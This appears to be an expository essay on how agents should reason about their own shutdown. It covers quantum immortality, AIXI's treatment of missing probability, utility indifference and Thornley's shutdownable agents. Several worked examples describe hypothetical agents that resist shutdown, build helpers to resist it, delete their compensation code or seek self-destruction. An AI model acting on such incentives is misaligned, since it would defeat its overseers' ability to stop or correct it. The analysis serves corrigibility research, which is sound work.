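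An agent that confuses the two probabilities will never catch its mistake. Suppose 600 robots each press a button that has a one in six chance of shutting them down, and 500 survive. Every survivor would have a perfect record if all the robots had forecast survival with certainty, and a small error if they had all forecast it with probability 5/6. But an engineer who scores all 600 forecasts by squared error would find a lower average error for the 5/6 forecast (0.139) than for certainty (0.167).

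### Quantum suicide

Some physicists and philosophers defend the inference under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality. On the older view, the possibilities "collapse" to a single outcome. Suppose a measurement with two equally likely outcomes decides whether the robot shuts down. If many-worlds is right, the robot will still be running in one branch but not in the other, so a next percept is certain to come in one of them.

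In *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (1997), the physicist Max Tegmark used this idea in a thought experiment usually called quantum suicide. Each time someone pulls the trigger, a gun measures a particle and then either fires or clicks, with equal probability. An experimenter standing at a safe distance hears a random mixture of shots and clicks. She then stands in the line of fire while her assistant pulls the trigger ten more times. If measurement collapses the wave function, she should expect to hear a click or two at most, then nothing. Tegmark argued that if many-worlds is right, she will hear ten clicks with certainty. Ten clicks have a probability of only one in 1,024 under collapse, so she could then reject collapse with 99.9% confidence. But in almost all the branches, her assistant would see that she had died, and Tegmark conceded that she could never convince anyone else.

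Tegmark did not think this applied to ordinary deaths. In remarks that Bruce (2004) quotes in *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, Tegmark says the trigger must be truly quantum, act before the victim can notice the outcome, and be almost certain to kill rather than injure. Most accidents and common causes of death fail at least one of these conditions. Bruce has doubts about the first condition, because chaotic processes quickly amplify small quantum differences. A program could meet the other two more easily than a person. If the power fails for good between two steps, the program receives no warning and no damaged version of it keeps running.

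### The immortality that David Lewis feared

The philosopher David Lewis drew a much broader conclusion in "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?", a 2001 lecture published in 2004. He argued that anyone who accepts many-worlds should expect to live forever, since even after a terrible accident the victim survives in some very faint branch. In a passage that *Expecting Immortality* (2007) quotes, he held that nobody should even slightly expect to experience being dead, since the dead experience nothing. According to Papineau, in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*, Lewis insisted that the rule linking expectations to branches covers only experiences, so a branch in which the agent has none gets no share of the agent's expectations.

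Lewis thought this would be a dreadful life. *Why We Shouldn’t Pity Schrödinger’s Kitty* (2019) summarises his worry that we would end up crippled, lonely, mentally infirm and deathly ill, but never dead.

Suppose a fall destroys a robot in 90% of branches, damages it in 9%, and leaves it unharmed in 1%. If the robot ignores the branches where it is destroyed and rescales the rest, it should expect damage with probability 90%. By the same calculation, its chance of being unharmed after two falls is 1%, and each further fall lowers it. The robot should also expect to lose its companions, because ignoring the branches where it is destroyed does not protect them.

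Papineau reports that Lewis took this as a reason to wish the many-worlds interpretation were false, but not to believe that it is. *Why We Shouldn’t Pity Schrödinger’s Kitty* replies that the real problem is deciding which future selves count as the same individual. It draws on Robert Nozick's theory that a person survives as whoever most closely continues them.

However, an agent can expect to die without expecting to experience death. *Expecting Immortality* suggests that the agent can do this by not expecting any further experiences. Suppose a person splits in two like an amoeba, and one of the two sees a bullet coming and dies. Before the split, half of the person's expectations should go to seeing the bullet and then experiencing nothing more.

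### Branches by weight

In his paper, Papineau replies to another philosopher, Peter J. Lewis, who imagined being invited to spend an hour in a box with Schrödinger's cat. The box has a 50% chance of filling with poison. Lewis argued that someone who accepts many-worlds should put their chance of emerging unharmed at 100%, because their only successor will emerge unharmed. Papineau calls this "premature renormalization" because the survivor should be certain of having survived, but the probability before entering the box is still 50%. Similarly, someone who wins the lottery will be certain of having won, but this doesn't make them likely to win when they buy the ticket.

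In many-worlds, each branch has a weight, which is the square of a number called the amplitude. Under the Born rule, these weights match the probabilities of ordinary quantum mechanics. In Tegmark's experiment, the branch with ten clicks has a weight of 1/1,024, and it gains no weight when the experimenter dies in the others. If she expects outcomes in proportion to their weight, she should give herself one chance in 1,024 of surviving, just as she would under collapse. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (Mallah, 2009) calls the belief in certain survival a fallacy and blames a misunderstanding of how probability works in many-worlds. *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (Papineau, 2004), a reply to Lewis, argues that many-worlds has a coherent account of probability.

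Papineau allows one exception, which would apply if branches existed only where some mind experienced them. There would then be no branch in which every mind had died, and so nothing to weigh against survival. But he notes that many-worlds theories need not make branches depend on minds, and several leading versions don't.

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies that Papineau assumes too much. Since every outcome happens, many-worlds contains only weights, and the dispute is about how an agent should turn those weights into expectations. The paper separates the question of what will happen from the question of which futures the agent should expect to find itself in, given that it will have successors somewhere. It accepts the Born rule for the first question, even when the outcome is the agent's own survival. Survival is certain only in answer to the second question, because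 that question assumes a survivor. On this account, even a believer in quantum immortality can agree that the robot's chance of being shut down is one half. The remaining disagreement is about which question should matter to the agent, and the paper treats that as a question of values.

Ignoring the branches without a survivor also makes an agent's expectations depend on tiny delays. Suppose the robot faces an even chance of instant shutdown. If it ignores the branch where it shuts down, it is certain that it will still be running a minute later. Now add a lamp that turns red one step before a shutdown and green otherwise. The robot has a next percept in both branches, so it should assign probability one half to seeing red and then nothing more. It could restore its certainty by ignoring every branch that ends within the minute, but then it would have to be certain that the lamp will turn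 green, and in half the branches by weight it would see red and know it had been wrong.

### A theory with no last observation

*Law without law* (Müller, 2017) builds a theory of physics in which an observer always has a next experience. The theory starts from the observer instead of an external world. A string of bits represents everything the observer perceives and remembers at a given moment, and a version of Solomonoff's mixture gives the chance of each possible next string. The mixture describes what the agent believes in AIXI, but in Müller's theory it determines what the observer will actually see, even if the observer is an insect too simple to have beliefs.

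Müller proves that, under certain conditions, these chances come to match those another observer would calculate from the laws of physics. One condition is that the first observer survives and remembers forever.

To see what happens without that condition, Müller imagines two guinea pigs, Alice and Bob, and a meteorite with a 99% chance of hitting Bob. The physics of Alice's world gives Bob's possible next states a total probability of 1%. The other 99% is semimeasure loss, which Martin and colleagues would interpret as Bob's chance of dying. But Müller's theory requires Bob to have a next state, so the branch in which the meteorite hits him doesn't affect what he will experience. Alice will probably see Bob die, but Bob will experience something else. Müller calls this "subjective immortality".

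Bob's experiences could continue without the meteorite missing him. Suppose the mixture gives a weight of 99.9% to Alice's physics, under which Bob has a 1% chance of a near miss, and 0.1% to programs that are certain to continue his experiences in some different way. A near miss has a weight of 0.999 × 0.01, or about 0.01, against 0.001 for the other programs. Counting only the cases in which his experiences continue, Bob has about a 91% chance of seeing a near miss. If his chance of surviving under Alice's physics were only one in a million, the other programs would have 99.9% of the remaining weight, and Bob would almost certainly experience something that Alice's physics does not predict.

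The theory cannot show that an agent should expect to persist, because this version assumes that each state is followed by one that is one bit longer. Müller suspects that Bob's immortality is an artefact of this assumption, which leaves no way to represent forgetting. Perhaps the meteorite would erase Bob's memory, and his path through the possible states would start again. Müller also thinks that quantum suicide probably wouldn't work in the theory.

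The same arithmetic makes sense for an ordinary agent if we read it as conditional belief. An agent that is 99.9% sure it faces a one-in-a-million chance of survival should expect to be shut down. But it should also believe that if it finds itself still running afterwards, it probably misjudged the danger.

### An hour beside the trigger

Suppose a program spends an hour beside a device that will delete it when an atom decays. The atom has a half-life of one minute, so if the device works, the program's chance of lasting the hour is one in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. An engineer is watching, and both start with odds of 999 to 1 that the device works rather than has a broken wire. At the end of the hour, the program is still running.

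For the engineer, each minute that the program survives halves the odds that the device works.

| Minutes survived | Odds that the device works | Chance of deletion in the next minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 to 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 31 to 1 | 48% |
| 10 | About even | 25% |
| 20 | 1 to 1,050 | 0.05% |
| 60 | 1 to 10¹⁵ | Almost zero |

The program should reach the same figures. If it treated its survival as certain either way, its odds would stay at 999 to 1, and it would disagree with the engineer by a factor of a billion billion, much as Sober's prisoner disagrees with the bystander.

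Before the hour begins, the engineer and the program can also both estimate the chance that they will talk to each other when it ends. If the device works, the engineer puts that chance at one in a billion billion. The program cannot reasonably be certain that the conversation will take place. Assuming it does, both can be certain that the program will be running. They agree on both probabilities, and seem to disagree only if the program gives the conditional one and the engineer gives the unconditional one.

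The program and the engineer can check the device by connecting it to a lamp that goes out when an atom decays. If the program still thinks the device works, it should expect the lamp to go out within ten minutes, while the engineer should expect it to stay lit.

Suppose the lamp does go out in repeated tests, but the program survives another full hour beside the device. A broken wire can't explain this. The program might conclude that quantum mechanics works normally except when its own life is at stake, but a hidden safety switch that disables the device whenever the program is at risk could also explain its survival. Even if the program and the engineer had given such a switch only one chance in a trillion, an hour's survival would make it about a million times more likely than luck. Both should also expect the switch to keep working. Many-worlds gives the engineer no reason to favour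 luck, because this outcome still has a weight of only one in a billion billion if the device works.

The comparison with an onlooker also casts doubt on Tegmark's claim that the experimenter would have evidence for many-worlds. An assistant who hears ten clicks has observed something with a probability of one in 1,024 under both many-worlds and collapse, so the clicks favour neither interpretation. The experimenter has heard the same clicks. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* attributes a similar argument to Papineau's second paper. According to that argument, the experimenter learns that there is a survivor and that she is that survivor, and many-worlds makes this no more likely than collapse does.

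*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* objects that this argument needs some hidden essence that makes a person who they are. If a person is only a chain of connected experiences, the surviving experimenter is the only one left after the shots whom "I" could refer to, so she learns nothing from "I am the survivor." But the assistant has successors in every branch and can judge that ten clicks were unlikely without assuming a hidden essence. If the experimenter insists that the clicks support many-worlds, she must explain why they are different evidence for her than for the assistant.

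Some dangers would leave no onlookers. In a story from the same paper, a well-tested theory implies that fusion reactors should destroy everything within five minutes by triggering vacuum decay, yet the reactors have run for over twenty years. The scientists conclude that many-worlds is true and that they experience only the branches where they survive. Twenty years contain about 2.1 million five-minute periods. Even if the chance of surviving each one were as high as one half, the chance of surviving them all would be one in 2 to the power of 2.1 million. If the scientists began with almost any doubt about the theory's prediction, however small, they should by then be nearly certain that it is wrong. Nobody in the story can find a better theory, but the scientists don't need one to conclude that the reactors are much safer than the theory implies.

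## What value should an agent give to a future it will not observe?

Two robots can assign the same one-in-ten chance that the next press will shut them down and still choose differently, because they value shutdown differently. A robot can learn from experience what a green lamp is worth, because the reward arrives with the percept. Shutdown brings no percept and therefore no reward, so experience can never correct the value a robot gives it, and that value has to come from the robot's design.

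### A zero that nobody wrote down

AIXI implicitly gives a value of zero to a future it will not observe, although this value is not in its definition. It values a plan by adding up the expected reward at each step, usually giving less weight to later steps. If a future ends early, the sum gains nothing after that point, which has the same effect as adding zeros.

Martin and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that a reward-maximising agent behaves the same whether death ends its percepts or brings an endless death-percept with a reward of 0. In the second case, the death-percept takes whatever probability the original environment leaves unassigned. The value of a policy is then the sum of two parts, one for ordinary percepts and one for death-percepts. The first part equals the policy's value in the original environment, because ordinary percepts have the same probabilities in both. The second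 part is zero because each death-percept has a reward of 0, so every policy has the same value in both environments.

A designer who never thought about death has still given it a value of 0. Whether that makes death worse or better for the agent than continuing depends on the other rewards.

### Certain death

Martin and colleagues separate value from belief by considering an agent that already knows its true environment, unlike AIXI, whose estimate of the danger can change. If one of the agent's actions leads to certain, immediate death, no percept can follow, so the action has a value of exactly 0. They also assume that at least one action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to decide.

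A fatal action is worth 0. If no reward is negative, the alternative to a fatal action must be worth more than 0, so the agent never takes the fatal one (Theorem 7). If every reward is negative, any action that might let the agent continue is worth less than 0, so the agent takes a fatal action as soon as one is available (Theorem 8). The two agents may have the same correct beliefs about which actions are fatal.

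Both theorems apply only when death is certain. An agent with positive rewards will still accept some risk of death if the reward for surviving is large enough. For example, it would accept a 10% chance of immediate shutdown to raise its future reward from 100 to 120, because 90% of 120 is 108.

Martin and colleagues suggest that Theorem 8 might be useful for AI safety. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to find a way, and nobody would have to specify in advance which behaviour should trigger this. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that a safe way for it to end itself is hard to design. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) adds that such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts itself down instead of doing its work.

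### Adding the same amount to every reward

In most reinforcement learning, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Suppose the weights an agent gives to successive steps sum to 1. If a percept is certain to arrive at every step, adding c to each reward raises the value of every policy by exactly c, so the best policy stays the best. If the percepts can stop, the value of a policy changes by

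c × (expected total weight of the steps the agent survives)

and this amount differs between policies. A positive c favours policies that keep the agent running, and a negative c favours policies that end it sooner. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is still harmless, because it leaves zero where it was.

The "perilous" environment of Wyeth and Hutter, where action 1 safely pays 1 and action 2 pays 2 but is fatal half the time, shows how large the effect can be. The steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that always takes action 1 therefore gets a value of 1. An agent that always takes action 2 has a 1/2 chance of receiving the first reward, a 1/4 chance of receiving the second, and so on, so its value is

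2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

The safe policy is better. The table shows what happens when a designer adds or subtracts the same amount from both rewards.

| Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 | Value of the safe policy | Value of the risky policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 102 | 101 | 34 | Safe |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Equal |
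| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | Risky |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | −1/3 | Risky |

Action 2's reward is exactly 1 higher than action 1's in every row, and the agent always knows that action 2 is fatal half the time. The rows differ only in where the rewards sit relative to zero. The designer could get the same reversal by leaving the rewards at 1 and 2 and adding an explicit death-percept with a reward of more than 1/2 at each step. If the designer shifts the death-percept's reward along with the others, adding a constant no longer changes which action the agent prefers.

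The comparison also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, the risky policy is worth about 0.02 on a scale where the safe one is still worth 1. An agent that cared only about its next reward would value the two actions equally, because a one-in-two chance of a reward of 2 is also worth 1.

### Assuming that the next percept will come

Solomonoff normalisation would rescale the probability of a percept after action 2 from one half to one. The risky policy would then appear to give a reward of 2 at every step and so have a value of 2, and the agent would prefer it to the safe policy. The agent's actual chance of survival would not change. Half of all agents that follow the risky policy shut down at the first step, and only about one in a thousand lasts ten steps.

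The figure of 2 is the policy's value to an agent that is certain to survive. It is misleading here because the agent's chance of survival depends on which action it chooses, and normalising hides that difference. Even if both actions were equally dangerous, normalising would make the agent too patient. An agent with a one-in-two chance of ending at every step has good reason to prefer early rewards, and normalising removes that preference.

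### Reading the gap as ignorance

Giving the missing probability a value of 0 makes sense if it really is a chance of death. But a program in AIXI's mixture that searches forever for its next output adds to the missing probability without predicting that the world will end. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability reflects real danger, and propose treating it as total ignorance about what comes next.

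Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a green lamp and 0.3 to a red lamp, and leaves 0.1 unassigned. On this reading, the two probabilities are lower bounds, and the other 0.1 can be divided between green and red in any way. The probability of green could be anything from 0.6 to 0.7. The model's credal set is the set of all probability distributions that fit these bounds.

An agent with a credal set has a range of expected values. If green gives a reward of 1 and red gives a reward of 5, the expected reward lies between 2.2 and 2.6, depending on which lamp gets the missing 0.1. The Choquet integral gives the lowest value in the range. For rewards that are never negative, we calculate it by finding the minimum probability that the reward is at least a given level, then integrating over all levels. This minimum is 1 for levels up to 1 and 0.3 for levels between 1 and 5, so the integral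 is 1 × 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2.

Over a longer interaction, the missing probability covers everything that might happen from that point on, so the worst case is the continuation that gives the least reward. If the lowest possible reward is 0, that continuation gives 0 reward forever, like the death-percept in Theorem 5. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals the standard value in this case. An agent that expects to die with some probability then behaves the same as one that has no idea what will happen and assumes the worst.

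The perilous environment doesn't meet this condition, because its only rewards are 1 and 2. The worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, so the Choquet integral is higher than the standard value. The risky policy still gets 2/3 from the steps it survives. The remaining steps have a total weight of 2/3 and now count as a reward of 1 each, which brings the total to 4/3. This is more than the safe policy's 1, so the agent chooses the risky policy. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards lowers the total to 2/3 and returns the agent to the safe policy, even though the environment never gives a reward of 0.

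The two readings differ most when rewards run from −1 to 0. The standard agent treats the missing probability as death, the best possible outcome, while the pessimistic agent treats it as an endless run of −1, the worst possible outcome. Under the Choquet integral, adding a constant to every reward does not change the agent's preferences, because the value of the worst continuation shifts too. The death-seeking in Theorem 8 therefore depends on both the sign of the rewards and the reading of missing probability as death.

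Wyeth and Hutter find a technical advantage in the Choquet integral. Under fairly mild conditions, an algorithm can approximate it from below, which is not generally possible for the standard value when rewards can be negative. But they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism and that a better-founded form of normalisation might be preferable.

Neither reading suits every case. In the perilous environment, the interaction ends by definition, so an agent that expects a reward of 1 afterwards is wrong. But a stalled program in AIXI's mixture isn't evidence that anyone is about to shut the agent down. The mixture's total loss adds together the gaps left by real endings and by stalled programs, so an agent that uses only the total must value both in the same way.

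### Giving each ending its own value

A designer can also replace rewards with a utility for each whole history, including histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter show how to extend AIXI in this way. A bridge-building robot could then give full utility to a history that ends just after it finishes the bridge, and none to one that ends with the bridge half built. The future after shutdown no longer automatically counts as zero, but the designer must decide what every possible ending is worth.

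Under some utility functions, an agent has no best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first acts at step t. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, so there is no best step to act on. If shutdown before the reward were worth 0, a small chance of shutdown at each step would solve this problem. With a 1% chance per step, the agent should act at step 10 or 11, which are equally good.

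### Paying an agent to be indifferent

If designers can choose the value of an ending, they can try to set it so that the agent has no reason to prevent or seek its own shutdown. Stuart Armstrong proposed this in 2010 and called it utility indifference. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes the principle as giving an agent that shuts down the reward it would have expected if it had continued. The agent doesn't have to be running to receive this reward, because the reward is only a term in the sum it uses to compare plans.

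In the perilous environment, let V be the value of the risky policy with this compensation. If the agent survives action 2, it gets a reward of 2 with a weight of 1/2, plus a future worth V/2. If it doesn't survive, its compensation is the same amount. So V = 1 + V/2, which gives V = 2. Normalisation gave the same value, but here the agent still correctly believes that action 2 is fatal half the time.

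Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove a general result of this kind for any event whose probability the agent cannot affect. Suppose the agent's total reward is a constant c whenever the event happens. Then

value of a policy = P(event) × c + (1 − P(event)) × (value if the event does not happen)

Since P(event) and c are the same for every policy, the best policy is the one that would be best if the event were impossible. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare this to betting on a coin. An agent whose reward is fixed whenever the coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, just as an agent certain of tails would.

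An agent's behaviour therefore can't show whether the agent disbelieves that it will be shut down or gives shutdown a fixed value. This also limits tests such as *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts shutdown requests into recorded tasks to see whether current AI agents stop.

Utility indifference can make an agent plan badly even when it works as intended. Suppose a robot is 90% sure that operators will shut it down at noon, whatever it does. It can make 10 parts this morning and none later, or spend the morning preparing and make 12 parts in the afternoon. The expected output is 10 parts for the first plan and 1.2 for the second. But an indifferent robot considers only what would happen if it kept running, so it chooses the second plan. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, makes this objection and adds that an agent that acts as if it will never be shut down has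 no incentive to preserve its ability to respond to a shutdown command.

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the compensation also has to match the agent's own estimate of the value of its future, even if that estimate is wrong. A robot that expects 10 from carrying on has a reason to resist shutdown if the engineers compensate it with 8, and a reason to provoke shutdown if they compensate it with 12.

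Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent has no reason to keep even exact compensation, because it would lose no expected reward by deleting the compensation from its own code. They suggest a slight adjustment to make it more stable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines a simple version in which the compensation equals the reward the agent expects once it has reached the shutdown button. In one example, the agent lets itself be shut down because it would get slightly less reward by avoiding the button. But the paper finds that this version does not always remove the incentive to go around the button.

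### Comparing only futures of equal length

Thornley instead proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, measured in steps before shutdown. Such an agent might prefer making 3 paperclips in two steps to making 2 in two steps, but it has no preference between either of these and making 1 paperclip in a single step. This differs from ordinary indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two prizes will prefer whichever one you add a dollar to, but adding paperclips to the shorter or longer future does not give Thornley's agent a preference between them.

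In practice, an agent's choice usually affects its chances of running for many different lengths of time before shutdown. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between those lengths won't give anything up to change the chances. He compares the agent to a customer who likes five ice-cream flavours and has no preference among them. If a wheel decides which flavour the customer gets, they won't pay a dollar to bias it.

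In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow a shutdown or resist it. If it allows the shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip now and has a 10% chance of running for another step, in which it would make 2 more. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but has a 90% chance of running for another step. The expected total is 1.2 paperclips for allowing and 1.8 for resisting, so an agent that maximised the expected total would resist. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each possible length of its run. If shutdown comes after one step, allowing gives 1 paperclip and resisting gives 0. If it comes after two, allowing gives 3 and resisting gives 2. Allowing is better in both cases, so the agent allows the shutdown.

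The agent knows that resisting would probably work, but its credence in each length does not affect the comparison. Thornley counts this as an advantage over making an agent falsely believe that shutdown is impossible. A false belief might be hard to instil, and the agent might later discover the truth or distort its other beliefs to protect the false one. He also argues that a competent agent never assigns zero credence to a possible length, because no evidence could then change its mind.

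When neither option is better at every length, the agent needs a way to weigh the lengths against each other. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, it adds up the expected utilities for the different lengths, on scales that its designers can set in training. Suppose it can add $1 to its user's bank account now, or invest and add $3 at the next step if it is still running. With equal scales, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. The sum doesn't include the probability of shutdown, so the agent would invest even if it learned that it had a 99% chance of being shut down first. Thornley's objection about pointless investments therefore also applies to his own agents, unless their designers foresaw the danger. The designers could have made the agent take the dollar by giving money in the shorter future more than twice the weight of money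 in the longer one.

An agent that ignores how likely it is to run for different lengths of time can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and it gets another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Its chance of reaching that step is 99% if it works and 1% if it steals. The expected total is about $100 for working and $3 for stealing. But the agent steals, because stealing yields $1 more whether or not it reaches the next step. Thornley replies that people could at least shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft.

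Such an agent still has a reason to avoid traffic, because Thornley defines shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal. A robot that a car has wrecked has not received the signal, so its future continues at zero utility. Suppose a robot expects the signal at step 5 whatever it does. If it crosses a busy road now, it has an even chance of getting 1 unit of utility at each of four steps or nothing at all, for an expected total of 2. If it waits one step for the road to clear, it is sure to get 3, so it waits.

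Thornley's agent therefore treats two kinds of permanent ending differently. It gives an accident a value of zero, as in Theorem 5, but it doesn't compare a signalled shutdown with carrying on. In the perilous environment, it would take the safe action if the danger were an accident. If the danger were instead a shutdown signal from the operators, and the safe action also carried a small chance of one, it would take the risky action, because 2 per step is better than 1 per step however long the run lasts.

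The agent's credence in shutdown can also re-enter its decisions indirectly, because how long it runs is evidence about the world. Suppose an agent is about to receive good or bad news with equal probability. After bad news, it will run for three steps and earn $2 in total. After good news, it will probably be shut down after two steps with $2, but it has a one-in-five chance of running for three and earning $5. Its average earnings across all three-step futures are $2.50. If it first builds a helper that will resist shutdown after good news, raising that chance to four in five, the three-step average rises to $3.33 and the two-step average stays at $2, so it builds the helper. Thornley accepts this result but expects the problem to be rare, because the agent must be able to commit itself before the news arrives and building a helper uses resources. Once the news has arrived, the agent no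 longer has a reason to spend resources on resisting shutdown.

### Is the price worth paying?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that agents like Thornley's give up too much performance. He compares them to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers a similar comparison by saying that the tax dodger prefers avoiding jail to going there, whereas his agent has no preference between a short future and a long one. This shows that the agent isn't making a mistake about its own goals, but its owner may still care a great deal about which future comes.

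Thorstad illustrates the loss with recent experiments by a team that included Thornley. The team trained small agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button lengthens the game. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each game length, and to choose almost evenly between the lengths. In Thorstad's example, pressing the button lets an agent collect two coins instead of one. An ordinary agent always presses it, while an agent with this training presses it about half the time and would do so even if the longer game offered a million coins.

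In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose that an agent rank obeying a shutdown instruction above any amount of success at its task. The agent compares options by the task only if they are equally good at following the instruction. This makes its credence in shutdown more important, whereas Thornley's proposal makes it irrelevant. After an order to stop, the agent would prefer a 99.9% chance of stopping to a 99.8% chance, no matter how much worse it did at its task. The ranking suits a clear order that calls for an immediate response. If it also covered orders that might come later, almost every action would slightly change the chance of obeying them, so the task would rarely affect the agent's choice.

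Thorstad suggests that an agent may not need special preferences, because a request to shut down is evidence about what will happen if it carries on. Suppose carrying on is normally worth 10 but would be worth −1,000 if it led to a disaster, and shutdown is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, carrying on is worth about 9. If an urgent request from its operators raises that estimate to 5%, carrying on is worth about −40, and the agent should shut down. But this works only if the agent believes its operators and cares about the disaster. An agent that maximised its own reward, as AIXI does, would count the disaster only insofar as it reduced the agent's own future rewards.

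## When does updating on survival change the best action?

An agent's credence can change without changing what it should do. A defender of the anthropic shadow can therefore grant that survival is evidence of safety and still hold that the evidence is useless. An unbroken record of survival can only make the danger look smaller. An agent that was willing to take the risk will continue whether or not it updates, and one that found the risk too great will never start. Only shutdown could show the agent that the danger was greater than it thought, and by then it is too late to act on that evidence.

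### The vase and the revolver

A form of roulette shows how updating on survival can change the best action. Between one and five of a revolver's six chambers hold bullets, and the player doesn't know how many. The player spins the drum before each shot and fires at a valuable vase. An empty chamber earns a reward, while a bullet destroys the vase and ends the game. The player can stop at any time and keep the vase.

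If n chambers hold bullets, firing until the vase breaks earns an average of (6 − n)/n rewards. Suppose the reward is $100 and the vase is worth $150. Firing is then worth $500, $200, $100, $50 or $20 with one, two, three, four or five bullets. A player who thinks all five numbers are equally likely values firing at $174 on average, and so starts. After one empty chamber, a player who updates by Bayes' rule raises that figure to $248, while a player who ignores the empty chamber keeps it at $174. Both figures are above $150, so both players keep firing until the vase breaks. If the vase is worth $200 instead, neither player starts, because the initial figure of $174 is below $200.

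However, this result depends on the player being free to refuse the first shot. Suppose someone forces both players to fire once at the $200 vase, and both find an empty chamber. The player who updates now values firing at $248 and continues, while the other still values it at $174 and takes the vase. Many real dangers, such as asteroid impacts, are like the forced shot because humanity never chose to face them.

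The result also depends on the game staying the same from one shot to the next. Suppose the revolver starts with one bullet. Before each later shot, someone tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, adds another bullet without telling the player. The reward is worth as much as the vase, so one more shot is worthwhile only if the chance of breaking the vase is below one half. By the sixth shot, a player who ignores survival expects 3.5 bullets and a 58% chance of breaking the vase. But revolvers that have gained many bullets have usually broken their vases by then. A player who accounts for this expects about 2.9 bullets and a 48% chance.

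The player who updates therefore fires six times, while the other stops after five at most. Even judged before the first shot, six shots is worth more, averaging 2.44 vases compared with 2.43 for five shots and 2.40 for four. The differences are small, but they refute the claim that information gained by surviving can never improve play.

### Two uses of one device

A smaller example shows why updating gives the better plan. An agent has a device that is either safe or has a one-half chance of shutting the agent down at each use, and the agent gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. The agent starts with 4 units of some good. It gains 3 more if it survives a first use and another 1.5 if it survives a second, but loses everything if it shuts down.

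| Plan | Chance of surviving | Units held at the end | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the device | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| Use it once | 75% | 7 | 5.25 |
| Use it twice | 62.5% | 8.5 | 5.3125 |

An agent that survives the first use and updates has a credence of one third that the device is dangerous, so it puts the hazard of a second use at one in six. Using the device again is then worth 5/6 × 8.5, or about 7.08, which is slightly more than the 7 units it already holds, so it continues. An agent that ignores its survival still puts the hazard at one in four, values the second use at 6.375, and stops.

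We can also choose the whole plan in advance without any updating. The second use makes a difference only if the agent survives the first. That happens with probability 0.5 if the device is safe and 0.25 if it is dangerous, so the expected gain from adding a second use is

0.5 × (8.5 − 7) + 0.25 × (0.5 × 8.5 − 7) = 0.0625

The weights 0.5 and 0.25 have the same 2 to 1 ratio as the agent's odds after updating. Bayes' rule only divides both weights by 0.75 so that they sum to 1, and this division cannot turn a gain into a loss.

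If 1,000 agents follow the two-use plan, 750 survive the first use. Of these, 625 also survive the second and gain 1.5 units each, while the other 125 lose 7 units each. The net gain is 62.5 units.

A record of survival alone can only favour continuing, so updating on it changes the best action only when an agent that ignored its survival would have stopped. In these examples, that happens because someone forced the first shot, the danger may be growing, or the later reward is smaller.

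### A thousand heads

In other games, a survivor may be tempted to see its luck as a sign of danger. *No Anthropic Evidence* describes one in which a hidden coin toss determines whether a gun is loaded. In each round, the player can toss a second, fair coin. If it lands tails, the gun fires, killing the player if it is loaded and setting the player free if it is not. The player can also quit at any time, with a 75% chance of being shot regardless of how the hidden coin landed.

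Suppose the player tosses 1,000 heads in a row. The player's credence that the gun is loaded should stay at one half, because a fair coin is equally likely to land heads 1,000 times whether or not the gun is loaded. This holds even though tails would have killed the player if the gun were loaded. Playing on carries about a 50% risk of death, which is better than the 75% risk from quitting.

The same mistake can make a player of the vase game too cautious. Suppose that before each shot, three of the six chambers are loaded with rounds from a bag containing an unknown share of blanks. A blank leaves the vase intact but earns nothing. After ten empty chambers and no blanks, a player who began with a uniform prior should still expect the share of blanks to be 50%, because an empty chamber has a probability of one half whatever is in the bag. A player who takes survival for granted would instead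 lower the estimate to 12%, reasoning that a survivor would have seen some blanks if the bag held many. If the vase is worth 1.5 rewards, another shot is worthwhile as long as the expected share is above a third, so this player stops too early.

### Empty moves after shutdown

Before first using the device, an agent can work out that using it twice is best. If it also knows that it will not update on surviving the first use, it can predict that it will stop after one, and it would accept a small loss to prevent this. Ignoring the evidence from survival is therefore reflectively inconsistent, meaning that an agent that follows this rule would choose, by its own standards, to replace it.

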